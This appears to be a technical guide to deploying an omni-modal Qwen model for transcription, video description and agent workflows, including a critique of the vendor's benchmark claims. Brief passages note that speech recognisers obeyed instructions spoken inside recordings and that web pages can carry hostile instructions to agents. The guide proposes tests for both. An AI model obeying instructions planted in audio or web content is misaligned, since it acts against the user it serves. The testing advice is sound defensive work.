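Either API will do for a single transcript. Responses is more convenient for a series of questions about one video, but it can drop input and instructions without warning, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Create a response*. It accepts input up to only about 80% of the context window, or roughly 800,000 tokens for this model, and cuts off the excess without an error. If a program sent five one-hour meetings with video, the model would answer without some of the material. Responses also applies the text in its `instructions` field to one request only, so a program that uses the field to tell the model to mark unclear words has to send that text again with every follow-up question.

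A question meant to check an earlier answer should go in a new request without the conversation history. Otherwise the model's input includes its first answer, and it may repeat any mistake in it.

The program can set the thinking effort for each request. The setting accepts seven values, but they map to only four levels: off, low, medium and xhigh (the default). Changing it from "high" to "max" does nothing, because the service treats both as xhigh.

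Alibaba's guide doesn't compare accuracy at the different levels. In its samples, the company turns thinking off for labelling customer calls and even for listing a recording's action items by owner. Turning it off is a sensible starting point for transcripts, subtitles and finding sounds, where the model mainly has to write down what the recording contains. Thinking is more likely to be worth using when the answer depends on several passages, such as which of three proposed deadlines the participants in a meeting agreed on, but it can't recover a word that noise covered up.

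The program should save only the answer from the reply. Chat Completions returns the reasoning in a separate field, `reasoning_content`, which a program could paste into the transcript by mistake.

The token counts show whether the service processed the whole soundtrack. An hour of audio should use 25,200 tokens, so a count of 12,600 would mean that half the sound is missing.

A reply can also stop early if it reaches the output limit, in which case the Responses API marks it "incomplete". For the Qwen3.8 series, that limit covers both the reasoning and the answer, so a low limit can cut off the transcript.

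### What the recommended prompts ask for

The shortest of several prompts Alibaba publishes for this model is for a transcript with speaker labels. Each line contains a start time, the words, an end time and a speaker number, with markers around every line and around the whole conversation. The format is unusual enough that Alibaba probably used it in training, so it may be safer to keep it and convert the output with a program. A reviewer can use the times to find a doubtful line in the recording.

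Another prompt locates a named sound. The user fills in a label such as `dog_barking`, and the model lists each occurrence's start and end times in decimal seconds. Alibaba rules out minutes-and-seconds notation and numbers stored as text, presumably so a program can calculate with the times directly.

However, this prompt doesn't specify what to return if the sound never occurs. Asking for the times of barking in a recording without a dog is a leading question, and audio models often answer those wrongly. Adding a request for an empty list in that case would help, as would testing the prompt on recordings without the sound.

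The prompt for timed video descriptions is more than a thousand words long. Alibaba asks for a lot of detail but puts accuracy first, and tells the model to leave out anything it can't confirm. Without that instruction, asking for a lot of detail makes the model more likely to fill gaps with plausible guesses.

Many of the other rules replace an interpretation with something a reviewer can see or hear. Applied to the recorded project meeting, they would work like this:

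- If the presenter smiles, the model describes the smile and does not add that the presenter is happy.
- If the presenter claims that sales doubled, the model attributes the claim to the presenter.
- If the numbers on a chart are too blurred to read, the model doesn't estimate them from the height of the bars.
- If two people look alike, the model identifies them by position, such as "the person on the left".

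The model also has to start a new paragraph when something changes, such as the speaker or the slide, rather than after a fixed number of seconds. Each paragraph then covers one event that a reviewer can find and check.

The drawback of leaving out unconfirmed details is that an event missing from the description may still have happened. If the description of a training video doesn't mention a safety warning, the presenter may have skipped it, or the model may have left it out because it couldn't confirm the words. Someone who needs to know can ask about the warning directly and allow "yes", "no" and "unclear" as answers.

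A second description prompt asks for separate lists of events, on-screen text and speech. The lists are easier to check than continuous paragraphs, because a reviewer can compare each piece of text with one frame. But the prompt also asks for as much detail as possible, including people's accents and the mood of the music, and doesn't tell the model to leave out what it can't confirm. It is probably more likely to produce invented details, so it makes sense to copy that instruction from the other prompt.

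A third version returns scenes and events as JSON, a text format that programs can read. A program can easily enforce the rules on times, which are that no event may end before it starts, run past the end of the video or fall outside its scene.

### Turning a customer call into JSON

Alibaba's main example of structured output is a recording of a customer asking about a delivery. One request returns the transcript, the customer's intent and the emotion. With the customer's Chinese translated into English, the sample result is:

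```json
{
  "asr": "Please check when this order will arrive.",
  "intent": "delivery_status",
  "emotion": "anxious"
}
```

The `asr` field holds the transcript. Alibaba's prompt limits `intent` to four labels and `emotion` to seven, and both lists include "unknown" so that the model doesn't have to guess. The model must judge emotion from intonation and pace as well as the words, and return an empty transcript if the speech is unintelligible. The sample turns thinking off and JSON mode on.

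JSON mode guarantees only that the brackets, quotation marks and commas are in the right places. The names and types of the fields can still vary. In Alibaba Cloud's *Structured output*, sample replies to requests for a person's name and age use `Name` in one case and `name` in another. One gives the age as the number 34 and another as the text "34 years old", on which a program that expects a number would fail.

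Some text models have a stricter mode, called JSON Schema, that enforces the fields, but it doesn't work with audio, images or video. If a program requests it for a recording, the service falls back to ordinary JSON mode without returning an error.

The sample therefore uses its list of permitted fields and labels twice, first in the prompt as guidance for the model and then in a validator on the user's computer. The validator catches some errors and misses others:

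| Problem in the reply | Valid JSON? | Passes the validator? |
|---|---|---|
| The transcript is in a field called `transcript` | Yes | No |
| The emotion is "worried", which isn't on the list | Yes | No |
| The customer asked for a refund, but the intent is `delivery_status` | Yes | Yes |
| The transcript has "Thursday" where the customer said "Tuesday" | Yes | Yes |

When validation fails, Alibaba suggests retrying or having a model rewrite the reply. Sending the recording again is safer for a transcript, because a model that rewrites text without hearing the audio might change the customer's words. After two or three failures, the program can pass the call to a person.

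Only people listening to the calls can find the errors in the last two rows of the table. A company could have two people label 200 calls independently and then compare the model with them, one label at a time. If 90% of callers are calm, a model that always answers "neutral" is right 90% of the time and finds no angry customers at all. The two people will also disagree on some calls, which shows how much weight the emotion label can bear. (Some jurisdictions also restrict reading emotions from voices.)

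The sample assumes a single speaker. If the phone system records each side of a two-person call on its own channel, the program can split the channels into two files, each with one known speaker.

### Invented and missing speech

Speech recognisers often invent words when nobody is speaking. Barański and colleagues found in 2025 that OpenAI's widely used Whisper large-v3 wrote text for 40.3% of clips without speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) summarises this work and lists typical invented text, including repeated acknowledgements, subtitle-style phrases and applause markers.

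The rate is much lower in ordinary recordings. Koenecke and colleagues reported in 2024 that about 1% of Whisper's transcriptions contained unsupported content, and that about 38% of those cases were potentially harmful or misleading. Long pauses made the problem worse.

Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash may do better or worse than Whisper, but the same test works on both. A user can send 100 clips of silence, typing, hold music and room noise. The correct transcript of each clip is empty, so any words the model returns are invented.

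Speech recognisers built on large language models have further typical errors. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) describes systems that translated speech without being asked, followed instructions spoken in the recording, repeated phrases or dropped large parts of the speech. An omni-modal model also uses a language model to write its transcript, so it could plausibly make the same errors.

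A simple program can find many of these errors by checking the language of each line, looking for repeated lines and counting the words. An hour of steady speech at 150 words a minute should give about 9,000 words, so a transcript of 4,000 is probably missing some of the speech. To test whether the model obeys spoken instructions instead of transcribing them, the user can include a recording in which somebody says "translate the next part into French".

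The standard measure of a transcript's accuracy is the word error rate, which compares the transcript with a correct one written by a person and counts the wrong words. The character error rate counts characters instead, which suits languages such as Chinese that don't put spaces between words:

$$\text{CER} = \frac{I + D + R}{N}$$

Here $I$, $D$ and $R$ are the numbers of characters the model inserted, dropped and replaced, and $N$ is the number in the correct version. *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) treats invented words as a special kind of insertion, so they raise the error rate, but often only slightly. If the model adds "we agreed to waive the fee" to six minutes of speech, about 5,000 characters, those 26 characters raise the error rate by about half a percentage point, roughly as much as a few harmless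 misspellings. It is better to count invented phrases separately and record how serious each one is.

Even strong speech recognisers can make serious inventions. In *HALAS* (2026), people labelled the text that seven recent recognisers invented when transcribing Earnings 22, a set of recorded company earnings calls. A language model then helped assess the severity of these inventions, and a substantial share were severe for every recogniser.

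Having another language model flag suspicious lines in the transcript isn't enough. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026) tested this on Whisper's output and found that ordinary language models missed many of the invented passages. A model given only the text can flag a phrase repeated ten times, but it has little basis for flagging a sensible sentence about a fee.

A second recogniser is a better check because it works from the audio. Qwen Cloud's *Convert files to text* describes Fun-ASR, a recogniser that can label speakers and timestamp each word. Alibaba advises against using speaker labels on audio longer than two hours. A program can compare the two transcripts and send only the differences to a person. The two models may still make the same mistake, especially if they learned from similar data, so a recogniser from another company would be more independent.

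A small sample can easily miss rare cases of invented content. If a model invents something in 1% of transcripts, the chance of seeing at least one case in $n$ transcripts is $1 - 0.99^n$, which is 26% for 30 transcripts and 95% for about 300.

### Sounds and sights that are not there

Models are less reliable on other sounds than on speech. Soi, Segalini and colleagues (2026), in *MISHAP-Bench*, tested ten audio models with 12,000 questions designed to mislead them. One question asked how many times a cat meows in a clip that contains only a doorbell. Other questions asked for facts that the clip couldn't establish, such as which microphone had recorded it. A model could answer correctly by rejecting the false premise or admitting that it didn't know. These are the percentages of answers with unsupported claims for three of the models:

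| | Speech | Other sounds | Music | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 14.7 | 40.4 | 54.4 | 36.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 27.7 | 33.0 | 47.6 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 47.4 | 66.0 | 77.5 | 63.6 |

All ten models did best on speech and worst on music. Errors should be much rarer with ordinary questions, and the test didn't include Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash. But Qwen3-Omni did far worse than the older Qwen2.5-Omni, so a buyer can't assume that each new Qwen model invents less. (The older model's low rate came partly from declining to answer. It did so on about three-quarters of the questions about outside facts related to speech and other sounds.)

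A neutral question such as "Which sounds occur between 2:00 and 2:30?" is safer than a leading one such as "How many times does the door slam?"

Soi and colleagues also tried four ways to reduce the errors. The most successful method compares the model's predictions with and without the audio and favours words that depend on the audio. It cut Kimi-Audio's error rate from 50.5% to 32.8%. The method requires control over how the model chooses each token, which hosted services generally don't give customers. A rough substitute is to send the same prompt with a silent file of the same length. If the answer still mentions a slamming door, that detail came from the question or from patterns the model learned in training.

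In a video, the sound can also mislead the model about the picture, and the picture can mislead it about the sound. *Mitigating Cross-Modal Hallucinations by Correcting Modality Misrouting in Omnimodal LLMs* (2026) describes AVHBench, a test with 1,136 questions about whether a model "sees" something it only heard and 2,290 about whether it "hears" something it only saw. *SVHalluc* (2026) covers a case closer to the project meeting, where speech misleads a model about what is visible. If the presenter says that sales fell while the chart shows a rise, the model may describe the chart as showing a fall.

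To check an important detail, the user can send the soundtrack and the silent video separately. For example, a slamming door should still appear in the answer about the soundtrack, and a claim about a chart should still appear in the answer about the silent video, where it can't have come from the presenter's voice.

### Real words from the wrong person

A transcript can get every word right and still attribute a promise to the wrong person. *OmniHalluc-L* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested for this kind of error with 1,800 pairs of claims about 638 videos averaging 24 minutes. One claim in each pair was true, and the other linked the same real words or events to the wrong speaker, moment or scene. The models saw one claim at a time and got credit only for accepting the true one and rejecting the false one.

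Random guessing would score 25%. Qwen3-Omni scored 41.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 76.5%. Qwen3-Omni scored only 37% to 38% on questions about whether sound and picture happened together, which were among the hardest for it. Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash may well have improved on this, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the best result in the test, got nearly a quarter of the pairs wrong.

Users can check important decisions with the same method. If the minutes record that Anna accepted the Friday deadline, the program can send one request asking whether Anna accepted it and another asking whether Ben did. If the model answers yes both times, somebody should listen to the recording. For an hour of audio, the two extra requests cost about 0.04 yuan to send, so users can afford to check every decision in the minutes.

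To measure the problem across a whole transcript, a person can label the speakers in a few ten-minute stretches and calculate how much of the speech the model labeled wrongly. The speaker numbers are arbitrary, so it isn't an error if the model calls Anna "speaker 2" throughout and the reviewer calls her "speaker 1". An error occurs when Anna's label changes or Ben gets the same one. Stretches with interruptions and similar voices are the most useful to check.

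### Inexact times and missed events

Alibaba's description prompt asks for times in hours, minutes, seconds and milliseconds, so every time looks exact to a thousandth of a second. In the same prompt, the company warns the model not to invent that precision and states what to aim for:

| Event | Expected precision |
|---|---|
| Chapters and long scenes | Seconds to minutes |
| Shot changes and ordinary actions | About half a second to a second |
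| Changes of speaker | A few tenths of a second |
| Clicks, impacts and short tones | About a tenth of a second |

These are also reasonable tolerances for a test. A reviewer can note the true times of 50 events and calculate, for each type, the share the model places within the tolerance. The direction of the errors is useful too. If every time is about 30 seconds early, the program is probably not adding the clip's start time.

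The targets for visual events aren't realistic for long files. Frames in an hour-long video are 1.76 seconds apart, so the model can't time a silent action to within half a second from the pictures alone. A program should round such times before showing them to anyone who might rely on the milliseconds.

To measure how many brief silent events the model misses, a user can record an hour-long test video in which somebody holds up a red card for half a second at 20 known moments, then ask the model to list every appearance of the card. The sampled frames should include about six of these appearances. If the model reports many more, it is probably guessing. The user can then send a two-minute clip around each appearance the model missed. If it finds the card in the clips, it probably missed the card earlier because too few frames were sampled from the long video, and shorter clips should solve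 the problem. If it still misses the card, shorter clips won't help, and a person has to watch for such events.

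## Building workflows that search, edit and create

Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash outputs only text, but it can use text to operate a video editor, an image generator or a search engine. When someone uses it to make a music video, the model writes instructions, the harness executes them, and other programs generate the images and edit the video.

### How a text-only model makes a music video

Suppose a user supplies a three-minute song and asks for a video to go with it. The model and the harness work in a loop:

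1. The harness sends the model the song, the user's request and a description of each available tool. The song takes 1,260 tokens.
2. The model works out the song's structure and writes a plan, with a start time and a description for every shot. The harness saves the plan as a file.
3. The model requests a clip for each shot. The harness passes the requests to a video generator, waits, saves the clips and returns their file names. (If the user has suitable footage, the model can choose from that.)
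4. The model writes the cutting instructions, for example as an FFmpeg command. The harness runs the command and returns the result or the error message.
5. The harness sends the finished draft to the model, which compares it with the plan and lists the faults.
6. The model requests changes to the faulty shots, and the harness carries them out. The loop ends when the model reports that the video is done, or when the harness reaches a limit on steps or spending.

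An omni-modal model has an advantage when inspecting the draft because it can process the pictures and the music together. But by default it gets only two frames per second. In a song with 120 beats a minute, that is one frame per beat, so a cut that comes 0.4 seconds early, which viewers would notice, can fall between the same two frames as a cut on the beat. A beat-detection program can supply the exact time of each beat, and the harness can compare these times with the cuts without involving the model.

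At 720p, the three-minute draft takes about 108,000 tokens and costs less than 0.09 yuan to send. If the harness keeps every draft in the history, nine of them nearly fill the context window. The history would pass 256,000 tokens with the third draft, and beyond that length the related Flash-Next model did badly at telling near-identical items apart. Since the drafts are almost identical, Omni-Flash might try to correct a fault it had already fixed. Keeping only the plan, the latest draft and a short list of changes is safer. After a change to one five-second shot, the harness can send just that shot, which takes about 3,000 tokens.

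### Web search and custom functions

Web search is the only built-in tool that Alibaba Cloud names in its advice on choosing this model. The model has no built-in video editor or generator, so developers have to connect those through function calling.

The developer describes each function to the model, including its name, its purpose and the information it needs. In simplified form, the model's request for one shot of the music video might look like this:

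```json
{
  "name": "generate_shot",
  "arguments": {
    "shot": 7,
    "seconds": 4,
    "prompt": "A woman waits at an empty bus stop in the rain"
  }
}
```

The request has no effect until the user's software acts on it, so the software can check it first and refuse a 400-second shot, or stop after 30 clips. For the recorded project meeting, a calendar function could reject dates in the past and invitations to people outside the company. These limits are more dependable in the software than in the prompt, where they only work if the model follows them.

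Web search is useful when the recording doesn't contain the answer. For example, a film commentary may need the name of an actor who appears for ten seconds. The model could guess the name from the face instead of looking it up, so it makes sense to ask for the URL of the page that supports each fact and have someone open a few of them. Web pages can also contain hostile instructions, which is a reason not to give an agent that searches the web unrestricted access to other tools.

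If the omni model's web search has the same regional limits as Qwen3.8-Flash's, customers in Frankfurt or Virginia will need to provide search as a custom function.

### What Qwen-MM-Plugins contains

Qwen-MM-Plugins already packages many of these functions, so a developer doesn't have to write them all. The toolkit is older than the model, although 凤凰网科技 reported that Alibaba open-sourced it when it released the model. Morishige (2026), in *I tried attaching eyes and ears to DeepSeek V4 Flash*, described a working installation on 11 August, more than five weeks before the model's release. Qwen didn't add several of the plugins for music videos, commentary and similar work until September.

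The toolkit has an Apache 2.0 licence, but the licence doesn't cover the services that the plugins call, such as video generators, which may charge for each use.

Each plugin has a skill, which contains written instructions for when and how a model should use certain tools. Most plugins also include an MCP server, which runs those tools. Qwen provides a guided installer for seven agents: Claude Code, CodeBuddy, Codex, Qoder, OpenClaw, Qwen Code and Gemini CLI. Others, including opencode and DeepSeek Harness, need manual setup. A team can therefore add the plugins to a coding agent it already uses from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

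These are the main plugins for working with video:

| Plugin | Added | What it does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| `video-edit` | 3 August | Generates and edits images, video and sound | Alibaba API key, FFmpeg, Node |
| `omni-memory` | 3 September | Builds a searchable record of a long video | Alibaba API key, FFmpeg |
| `omni-chatcut` | 10 September | Makes music videos and film commentary, and translates videos | Generation and omni-model services, FFmpeg |
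| `omni-video2note` | 10 September | Turns a tutorial video into an illustrated PDF | Alibaba API key, FFmpeg |
| `omni-skill-creator` | 16 September | Turns a demonstration video into a skill | Alibaba API key, FFmpeg |

Qwen lists `video-edit` under its vision models, such as Qwen3.8-Max, and the other four under its omni models. Another plugin, `omnidr`, uses web pages, documents and other videos to research a question about a video, and writes up the results as a web page.

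For film commentary, the model has to find scenes that match the narration. In a two-hour film, the frames it receives are about three and a half seconds apart, so the timestamps it gives for silent moments will often be too imprecise for a clean cut. Shot-detection software can move each cut to the nearest shot change, or the harness can send the model a short clip around the planned cut to get a more precise time.

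The translation tool in `omni-chatcut` is meant to preserve the different speakers. It uses an optional outside dubbing service to produce the translated voices. Timing is likely to be difficult, because a line that takes three seconds in Chinese may take four in English. The agent then has to shorten the translation, speed up the voice or let the line run into the next one. A program can find these cases by comparing the length of each new recording with the gap it has to fill.

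An employee could record how to file an expense claim, and `omni-skill-creator` could turn the recording into instructions for an agent to follow later. The recording should be short and narrated, because the sampled frames may miss a quick click that nobody mentions. It also shows only the steps the employee took, so the skill may not explain what to do if, for example, a later claim is missing a receipt.

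`omni-memory` suits archives that are too big for one request. Only five one-hour meetings with video fit in the context window, but an agent can search the records of many more. Each record covers who was present, what they said and how they said it. Searches will miss anything the model left out of a record, so users still need the original videos for checking.

### How the recording reaches the main model

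Even when Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash is an agent's main model, the one that plans the work and chooses the tools, it may not receive a recording's audio directly. According to Qwen, most harnesses can't yet pass audio to the main model, so the plugins send it to a model through the API and return the result as text. If an audio or video file is too large to send inside a request, the plugins can automatically use temporary storage in Alibaba's cloud. Developers then don't have to host the file themselves, but companies with confidential recordings should know about this storage before installing the plugins.

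This arrangement brings back some of the weaknesses of a chain of separate models, because the agent receives only the information it requests. If it requested a transcript of the project meeting, it would again miss the figure. It would do better to ask which figure the presenter was pointing to, or to request a description of everything visible whenever someone says "this".

Morishige found a similar difference with a photograph of two construction workers. When the main model received the photograph itself, it noted reflective strips on a vest, judged that a walkie-talkie was not protective equipment, and pointed out that the workers' hands and lower legs were hidden. When another model was sent a question about the photograph, it returned less detail because it answered only that question.

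### The plugins with a text-only model

Morishige's main aim in the trial was to use the plugins with DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap text-only model that rejects any request containing an image. DeepSeek planned the work and wrote code, while an omni-modal model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, answered questions about pictures and sound. Nemotron ran on a DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI. The trial shows that the plugins can work without any Qwen model, and that the main model doesn't have to be omni-modal.

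DeepSeek could not use the plugin tools that pass an image straight to the main model. The tools that send media to another model and return text worked, although transcription needed a one-line correction for Morishige's server. Qwen has since accepted that correction into the toolkit.

Morishige then gave DeepSeek a web form in which the submit button stuck out of its box. DeepSeek took a screenshot and used Nemotron to confirm the fault. It calculated that the contents needed about 382 pixels but had only 312, and changed one line of code to fix the problem. It then took another screenshot, but treated Nemotron's verbal confirmation as unreliable and requested the positions of the button and the box. On a scale of 0 to 1,000, the button's right edge was at 639 and the box's was at 655, so the button was inside.

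This is the same loop as in the music video, and measuring the result made the final check much stronger. A program can check for many other video faults in a similar way, such as subtitles that run off the screen, a video that is longer or shorter than its song, and stretches that are silent or completely black.

The trial also showed how much reasoning can slow an agent down. Nemotron took 16.3 seconds to list the protective equipment in the photo with reasoning on and 2.1 seconds with it off. At those speeds, 50 checks would take almost 14 minutes with reasoning and less than two without it. The typical answer was still correct without reasoning, but one of the three runs missed the vest. Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash also reasons by default, so a user could turn reasoning off for routine checks and leave it on for the final check.

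Anyone who installed the plugins in August should check which model the plugins call. During the trial, the audio and video tools requested the far more expensive Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus by name.

### What Alibaba has demonstrated

According to 凤凰网科技, Alibaba presented the model as able to handle whole workflows, including writing meeting minutes and carrying out the resulting tasks, making music videos, translating short dramas and producing commentary on full-length films. The launch report doesn't give the number of attempts behind each example, the amount of human editing or the cost.

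A finished example shows that the tools can work together, but not how reliably. To plan, a company needs to know how many of its own videos come out usable and how long people spend repairing the rest. Agent benchmarks can help compare models, but a team that translates short dramas would learn more from running 20 typical episodes through the whole process.

### The Sichuan dialect experiment

Alibaba also had Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash improve another model, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. In 12 hours, it cut that model's character error rate on Sichuan dialect from 25.79% to 15.30%, a 41% reduction. The improved model's transcripts would still need a lot of correction.

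The agent presumably worked in the same kind of loop, with a training program in place of the video editor. The model would write or change the training code, the harness would run it, and the model would use the resulting error rate to decide what to try next.

凤凰网科技's report of the experiment leaves out most of what a reader would need to judge it:

- **Data:** If people had already collected and transcribed the dialect recordings, they had done a large part of the work. If the agent found or created the training data, the result is more impressive.
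- **Tools and human help:** The agent may have started with a working training program or written its own. People may also have chosen the method, fixed crashes or stopped bad runs.
- **Test:** The recordings used for the final score should have been hidden from the agent. If it tried many versions and kept the one with the lowest error rate on those same recordings, the gain could be partly luck.
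- **Baseline:** The 25.79% is the small model's score before the work began. A standard training script with the same data and computing time might also have reached 15%, and so might an engineer.

The baseline matters most in judging how much credit the agent deserves. Training a small speech model on examples of a dialect it handles badly is a familiar way to improve it, so a large gain is not surprising. A fair comparison would give the same data and computers to an engineer, a simple script that tries different settings, and another AI model in the same harness.

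The experiment suggests that AI can do useful work on AI models, and that this model can keep a technical task going for hours. But the 12 hours are elapsed time, and the agent may have spent much of it waiting for training runs to finish, so the experiment doesn't show that the model can do a task that would take a person 12 hours.

The experiment is much weaker evidence that AI can improve the best models. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B is a small model from an older generation, and Alibaba Cloud lists Sichuan dialect among the inputs that Qwen3.5-Omni understands. Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash probably understands it too, so it may have written transcripts for the smaller model to learn from. In that case, the experiment transferred an existing ability to a smaller model. To show that the process is self-reinforcing, researchers would need an agent to improve a model as strong as itself, and evidence that the improved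 model is better at the next round of research.

Transferring an ability this way could still be valuable to a company that needs a small speech model on its own computers. The company would need to test the resulting model on new speakers and on ordinary Mandarin, since training on one dialect can make a model worse at other speech.

### How long workflows fail

Small error rates add up over many steps. If each of 50 steps succeeds 95% of the time and nothing catches the errors, the chance of getting through all of them is

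$$0.95^{50} \approx 0.08$$

If a check catches 80% of the errors and the harness repeats each step it flags once, the success rate per step rises to $0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.8 \times 0.95 = 0.988$. The chance of completing all 50 steps correctly is then about 55%. This assumes the errors are independent and any one error ruins the result. In practice, an awkward cut may not matter, and a misunderstanding in the plan can spoil every shot.

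The most dangerous errors produce no error message. Morishige sent requests with audio to two hosted versions of Nemotron. Both reported success but had dropped the audio, and the reply asked the user to upload an audio file. A person would notice this immediately, but an automated workflow might save the reply as the transcript and summarise it. The token counts showed the problem because they covered only the text, so a harness can check them after every request that contains a recording.

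An agent can also build on a misreading. In the same trial, a model mixed up the columns in a screenshot of a table with very small text and gave a wrong answer. If an agent puts a misread number into a script, the narration, subtitles and chart in the finished video may be consistent with one another but wrong. It therefore helps to link each important fact to the moment or page it came from.

Some errors go undetected because the same model makes the plan and checks the result. Suppose the model interprets "night" in a song as "knight" and plans a shot of a man in armour. When it compares the draft with the plan, the armour matches. A separate request that includes the song and the video but not the plan is more likely to reveal the mistake, although the model may misinterpret the word again.

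The Qwen team noticed that Qwen3.5-Omni followed instructions less well as conversations grew longer. A harness that shortens the history may also leave out something the user asked for at the start, such as keeping customers' names off the screen. The harness should store such requirements separately and include them in every request.

Written instructions for tools don't guarantee that the model will choose the right one either. Morishige ran 13 trials with the plugin's skill and 13 without it. The model used the tool for locating objects in 46% of trials with the skill, compared with 15% without it, apparently because it treated a request to list things as a request to locate them. With so few trials, the difference could be chance. Naming the tool in the request seemed more reliable.

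### Where a person should check

The best time for a person to check is just before an error becomes expensive or hard to undo. The right moment depends on the workflow:

| Workflow | When to check | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Music video | Before generating the clips | Misheard lyrics, unsuitable shots |
| Film commentary | Before recording the narration | Wrong names, invented plot events |
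| Video translation | Before dubbing | Changed meaning, wrong numbers, lines given to the wrong speaker |
| Notes from a tutorial | Before sharing the PDF | Wrong commands, settings or version numbers |
| Skill from a demonstration | Before an agent first uses it | Missing steps, passwords visible in the recording |
| Tasks from a meeting | Before sending invitations or messages | Wrong person, wrong date, proposals recorded as decisions |

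For a long video, it also helps to produce the first 30 seconds before the rest, so that a reviewer can reject the style or voice without wasting much work.

Someone should watch the finished video at normal speed with the sound on. A flash of the wrong picture or a click in the sound may last only a few hundredths of a second, and the model's input may not include a frame of the flash or a clear sound of the click. For translated videos, the reviewer needs to understand both languages, because someone who knows only the new one can judge whether a line sounds natural but not whether it matches what the speaker said.

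The harness should give the agent copies of the recordings to work on, so that a mistaken command can't overwrite the originals. It should also require a person's approval before the agent publishes, deletes or buys anything. Qwen's plugin for operating cameras, robot arms and laboratory equipment goes further, with an emergency stop and safety limits enforced by the computer that controls the hardware.

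Saving the plan, every tool request and every intermediate file makes errors much easier to fix. If a reviewer finds a wrong name in minute 40 of a film commentary, the team can trace it to the script, correct that line and redo only the affected narration and cuts.

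## Judging the benchmark claims

Alibaba's published scores show large gains over Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus in agent tasks, long video and telling speakers apart, but the older model often made fewer errors in ordinary transcription. Almost all of these scores come from Alibaba itself, so a buyer needs to test the model on their own recordings.

On launch day, 凤凰网科技 reported that the new model's average score across 30 evaluations was more than 26% higher. It also reported gains of 36.5 points on the agent test WildClawBench-MM and 22.3 on AgenticVBench, and a score of 69.6 on UniClawBench. According to the report, the model surpassed Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in overall audio ability and was close to it in audiovisual ability.

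The Qwen team published the full tables the same month in a technical report, *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026). According to the report, the model has the same sparse attention as Flash-Next, and the team extended its context window from 262,144 tokens to a million at the end of its training. That makes a drop in recall like Flash-Next's more likely, and the report has no scores by input length that would rule it out.

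### Where the 26% comes from

TechNode also reported a gain of more than 26% across 30 evaluations, but the technical report gives more than 25% across 29. The technical report describes the evaluations as audio reasoning, audiovisual reasoning and audiovisual agent tasks but doesn't list them. The team may have dropped one test or regrouped several. Dropping one test with a gain as large as AgenticVBench's would lower the figure by about one percentage point.

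The percentage is a relative gain in an average, which is easy to misread as a gain in points or as an improvement on every test. These four tests have invented scores:

| Test | Old model | New model | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0% |
| B | 70 | 70 | 0 | 0% |
| C | 40 | 60 | 20 | 50% |
| D | 10 | 40 | 30 | 300% |
| Average | 50 | 62.5 | 12.5 | 25% |

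The average rises by 25%, but a customer whose work resembles test A or B sees no improvement. Low starting scores leave more room for improvement, and they also make any given gain a larger percentage of the old average. If the old model had averaged 80, the same 12.5 points would be a gain of only 16%.

Alibaba's real scores follow a similar pattern. Across the 22 audiovisual and agent benchmarks in the technical report, weighted equally, the older model averages 55.9 and the new one 69.2, a gain of 13.3 points, or 24%. Half of that gain comes from five tests on which the older model averaged 39: OmniVChat-Bench, WildClawBench-MM, ProactiveVideoQA, StreamingBench and AgenticVBench. On the other 17, the gain is 14%.

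The report also has 13 benchmarks for locating sounds, understanding audio and music, and answering spoken requests. The average rises by 7% on those 13 and by 17% on all 35. Alibaba's figure is therefore plausible for a selection weighted towards video and agents, but it's a poor guide to the gains for audio-only work.

(The report contradicts itself on one of the five tests. According to the text, the two models tied at 89.0 on OmniVChat-Bench, but two tables give the older model 52.1. The text is probably wrong. If it's right, the 24% becomes 20%.)

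### Better at meetings, worse at plain transcription

The audio results vary a lot by task. Some of the main ones are:

| Test | What it measures | Better score | Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AliMeeting | Word errors by speaker, Mandarin meetings | Lower | 89.6 | 17.2 | 53.1 |
| MLC-SLM | Word errors by speaker, English conversations | Lower | 63.9 | 14.2 | 26.6 |
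| WenetSpeech (Net) | Word errors, Mandarin from the internet | Lower | 3.7 | 4.8 | 14.2 |
| FLEURS | Word errors, 60 languages | Lower | 7.2 | 9.3 | 7.9 |
| OmniLingua-LongAudioASR | Word errors, long recordings | Lower | 6.9 | 9.3 | 12.9 |
| LongAudioSpan | Correct answers about long audio | Higher | 74.4 | 82.7 | 79.3 |
| MMAU | Speech, sounds and music | Higher | 81.9 | 81.8 | 76.9 |
| VoiceBench | Answers to spoken requests | Higher | 92.9 | 91.6 | 92.3 |

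The first two rows count a word as an error if the model gets it wrong or gives it to the wrong speaker. The improvement is very large, and this is the most relevant result for someone who wants minutes of a meeting. But the older model's scores look more like a failure to produce usable speaker labels than a failure to recognize words. Its error rate was 100% on AISHELL-4, another set of Mandarin meetings, yet it got only 4.8% of words wrong on ordinary meeting transcription without speakers. The new model's error rate on a Mandarin meeting is still 17%, or roughly one word in six.

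For a single speaker, the older Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus made fewer errors on three of the tests in the table. It was also slightly better at translating speech from FLEURS. A company that uses the older model to transcribe lectures in many languages could lose accuracy by switching, although it would pay far less.

The claim that Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash is ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash in audio is mostly correct. The Qwen model has large leads in music, Mandarin, meetings with several speakers, and locating sounds. Gemini is ahead in transcription and translation across 60 languages, and on all three tests of spoken interaction.

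### Close to Gemini on video, with some help from the choice of tests

Gemini 3.8 Flash scored higher than Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash on seven of the nine tests of understanding and reasoning about video with sound. The gap was largest on LVOmniBench, which uses long videos (70.7 against 63.3). Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash did better on most of the interaction tests, so "close" fairly describes the overall result.

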